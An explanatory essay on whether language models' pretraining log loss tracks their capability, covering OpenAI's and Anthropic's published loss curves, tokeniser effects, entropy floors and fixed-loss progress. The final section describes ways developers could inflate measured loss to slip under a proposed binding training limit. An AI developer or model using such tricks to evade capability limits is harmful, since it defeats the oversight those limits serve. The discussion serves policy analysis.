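Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, tested the claim on 31 public language models with 1.3 to 72 billion parameters. Nineteen were general-purpose models, and the rest specialised in code or mathematics. The researchers measured "intelligence" by average scores on 12 benchmarks, and compared the scores in each area with how well the models compressed related text:

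| Area | Text the models compressed | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and common sense | 131 million characters of web pages | 5 |
| Coding | 98 million characters of code, mainly Python | 3 |
| Mathematics | 101 million characters of mathematics papers | 4 |

All the text dated from June to October 2023, the newest available, which reduced the chance that the models had trained on it. The researchers measured bits per character because the models split text into tokens differently. They also limited every model to a context of 1,900 tokens because the benchmark questions were short, and skill at using long contexts would have improved a model's compression without helping its benchmark scores.

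In each area, the correlation between bits per character and average score was about −0.95, so a straight line accounted for roughly 90% of the variation in scores. The relationship also held for most of the individual benchmarks. Earlier studies had found similar patterns among models from a single series, but these models came from nine or more series with different designs and training data.

The correlation doesn't show that better compression causes higher scores, since more training data and computing power improve both. Log loss can still serve as a measure of ability as long as the two keep improving together. The linear trend can't continue indefinitely, because no score can exceed 100%. Huang and colleagues also left out poorly trained models, whose scores are mostly noise.

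A more serious limitation is that they tested only base models, which have finished pretraining on large amounts of text but have had no further training. They had a good reason, since a model trained further to respond to requests no longer predicts arbitrary text well enough to serve as a general compressor. But they also relied on a common belief of the time, that a model acquires its intelligence in pretraining and that later training changes it little.

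### OpenAI's loss curve

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the log loss of the company's base models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) describes pretraining as "training a compressor" and argues that progress in compression is key to understanding progress in AI. He published the figures with a proposal that AI developers agree on limits, based partly on log loss, and stay within them until they can monitor AI behaviour better.

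The test data is a fixed set of code from OpenAI's codebase, which the company kept out of training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. These figures are in nats per token, as *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains, and correspond to perplexities of 2.7, 2.5 and less than 2.2. A model at 0.76 would compress the code to a file 23% smaller than GPT-3.5 would, if it used the same tokens as GPT-3.5.

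The loss has fallen very unevenly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), from the evaluation organisation METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data on 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years apart, differed little in loss. GPT-5.2 was far more capable, so most of OpenAI's progress in those years must have come from further training of the base models.

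Mowshowitz also describes doubts about the curve. OpenAI switched to a larger vocabulary with GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for this. Longer tokens raise the loss per token even when compression stays the same, so the switch could have hidden some progress. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but points out that OpenAI acknowledges having little held-out data.

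Pachocki reports that a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's best internal model in November was at 0.732 and, at the recent pace, would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months. But Pachocki does not know what those capabilities will be. Mowshowitz quotes AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

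The mathematical results also show that a model can do original research well before it can imitate human writing perfectly. In 2024, Liu combined the judge calculation with the known relationship between computing power and loss, and estimated that a model able to write human-like science papers would cost about 200 years of world economic output.

### Equal losses, unequal abilities

Anthropic's chief science officer replied two weeks later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But the measurement leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model attempts tasks and becomes more likely to make the kinds of attempts that score well.

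To measure capability, Kaplan used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one number. On the original scale, Epoch AI gives GPT-4 a score of 126, GPT-4o 129 and GPT-5.5 Pro 162. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of Kaplan's post, lists the losses and scores from Anthropic's charts. These are some of them:

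| Model | Log loss on the company's own test | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
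| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's log losses are not comparable, because each company used its own data and units. Their models' scores are only roughly comparable, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the publicly available one. Anthropic's score for Claude Fable 5, 169.9, is also well above Epoch AI's 162.5.

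Comparisons within each company don't have these problems. From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss fell by only 0.002. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the score rose by another 27 points while the loss fell by 0.141. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the 22-point gain to reinforcement learning. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, which would explain why GPT-4o and o3 have nearly equal losses.

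A model with lower loss can still be less capable. GPT-4.5 predicts OpenAI's code better than o3's base model does, but it scores 12 points lower than o3. Similarly, Anthropic's internal model from August has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but scores slightly lower.

Models such as o1 and o3 write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI says that this doesn't reduce a model's perplexity. This makes sense because log loss weights every token equally in text the model didn't write, and most of those tokens are not answers to difficult questions. A benchmark, by contrast, scores the final answer, however many tokens the model used to reach it.

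*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan as concluding that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability but not an upper one. The lower bound holds only loosely, because it depends on what developers do with a base model. GPT-4.5, for example, lacked some of o3's abilities despite its lower loss (0.876 versus 0.902).

机器之心 reports that Kaplan still considers loss a much better guide to capability than the total computing power used in training. Better algorithms have let developers reach lower losses with less computing, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations each.

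### How fast ability rises at a fixed loss

The table contains too few models to estimate how much of recent progress is independent of log loss. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, made such an estimate from 19 reasoning models whose weights are public. Their developers released them between January 2025 and July 2026, and they range from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov measured the log loss of each base model, corrected for differences between tokenisers, and fitted an equation of this form to the capability scores of the finished models:

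score = a − b × log loss of the base model + c × release date

The equation accounts for 90% of the variation in scores. The date coefficient, c, is 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0, so a model scores about 7 points higher than one that appeared a year earlier with an equally good base model. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period. Ability at a fixed loss therefore rose 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier, with a confidence interval of 35% to 75%.

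The date in this equation stands for everything other than log loss that improved over time, including reinforcement learning and the amount of reasoning a model does before it answers. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to models from developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which may not follow the same trend. The estimate also comes from a period when developers could improve their base models. If they couldn't, they would probably put more effort into everything else, and c might rise.

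Ivanov's result is consistent with the earlier correlation. Log loss predicted benchmark scores very well among base models from about the same time. Over a longer period, the relationship shifts because developers get higher scores from models with the same log loss.

Ivanov's measurements also bear on one objection to OpenAI's curve, that the loss on code may have fallen because developers now include more code in training. Ivanov measured losses on three mixtures of recent web text, code and miscellaneous material. The losses on the three mixtures were strongly correlated, and the 52% hardly changed with the choice of mixture. These results make the objection less likely to matter in general, but they don't rule out an effect specific to OpenAI's codebase.

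Such an effect might explain another mismatch. According to 机器之心, METR estimated the acceleration in OpenAI's loss at 4 to 10 times, but found that the capability index had not accelerated nearly as much.

### A few tokens can matter most

Log loss averages over every token, and the tokens that determine whether a model succeeds at a task may hardly affect the average. Suppose further training raises a base model's success rate on a certain kind of problem from 1% to 90%. The probability of any particular correct solution is the success rate times that solution's share of all correct attempts. If the shares stay the same, the total log loss on a correct solution falls by ln 90, or 4.5 nats. That is 6.5 bits, which would shorten a compressed file by less than one byte.

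For a solution of 1,000 tokens, the improvement is 0.0045 nats per token, about a fifth of the yearly improvement in OpenAI's models before 2026. If one document in a hundred contains such a solution, the overall average improves by 0.000045 nats per token. A model could reduce its average loss by the same amount by learning how a company formats its copyright notices.

The same arithmetic helps explain why reinforcement learning can work so well. The base model in this example already produces a correct solution once in a hundred attempts. Training only has to make correct solutions more frequent, which can greatly raise the model's benchmark score without teaching it much that would help it predict ordinary text.

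Small reductions in loss can have large effects on long tasks. If a task takes 500 steps and a model gets each one right with probability 99%, it completes the whole task 0.7% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 61% of the time, though the log loss on each correct step is only 0.009 nats lower. This may be one reason why models can gain striking new abilities when their average loss falls only modestly. Predicting those abilities would require knowing which tokens had improved, which the average doesn't show.

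### Different tokens, different tests

OpenAI's best released model has a loss of 0.761 and Anthropic's has 0.237, but these numbers alone don't show which predicts better. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's tokeniser splits words into many more tokens. That lowers the loss per token without improving compression. Converting the losses to bits per byte corrects for this difference.

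Even with a common unit, researchers have to choose which data to test on. Huang and colleagues used a separate corpus for each ability because a model that compresses one kind of text well may do worse on another. Other developers can't train on private code, but they can't test their models on it either. If a developer publishes the test set, later models may be trained on it. Ivanov used only data from after the models' training. Newly written text avoids both problems for a while, but the test has to change with each generation of models.

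### The unknown floor

A model's average log loss can't fall below the entropy of the source, and nobody knows the entropy of OpenAI's code. Some of that code is bound to be unpredictable, because programmers choose variable names and the wording of comments partly by taste, and no model, however able, can predict these choices with certainty. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists the unknown minimum among four difficulties that Pachocki acknowledges.

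How we interpret the loss curve depends on its floor, the entropy. Suppose the loss falls from 0.91 to 0.76. If the entropy is 0.30, the avoidable part has fallen from 0.61 to 0.46, a reduction of a quarter. If the entropy is 0.70, it has fallen from 0.21 to 0.06, a reduction of more than two-thirds. In Liu's version of the Turing test, the number of tokens an ideal judge would need to reach odds of 100 to 1 would rise from about 8 to 10 in the first case and from about 22 to 77 in the second. The same curve could therefore mean that the model is progressing slowly towards perfect prediction or that it has almost reached it. With a floor of 0.70, most of the range in which Pachocki expects new capabilities would also be unreachable.

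### A model that never writes "Z"

Ivanov gives an example of a capable model with a terrible log loss. Suppose the model gives zero probability to every token that contains the letter Z. The first Z in a test text makes its log loss and perplexity infinite, but the model could still do almost anything that doesn't require that letter. Larsen and colleagues use the same example to argue that developers could manipulate the measure.

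A very low probability can raise the loss substantially even if it isn't zero. If one test token in a hundred contains a Z, and the model gives each of these a probability of 2⁻²⁴, its average loss rises by about 0.16 nats per token. The loss of OpenAI's models has recently been falling by that much each year.

机器之心 lists several less obvious methods, described by Kaplan, that can raise a model's measured loss without making the model worse after reinforcement learning. They include changing how the learning rate declines at the end of pretraining, adding a second training objective, and testing the model on data in an unfamiliar format. Customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss, so a developer would lose almost nothing by raising it. To lower a score that combines many benchmarks, a developer would have to make the finished product worse or misreport the results. Developers who publish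 their losses voluntarily have little reason to inflate them, but a binding limit on log loss would give them one.
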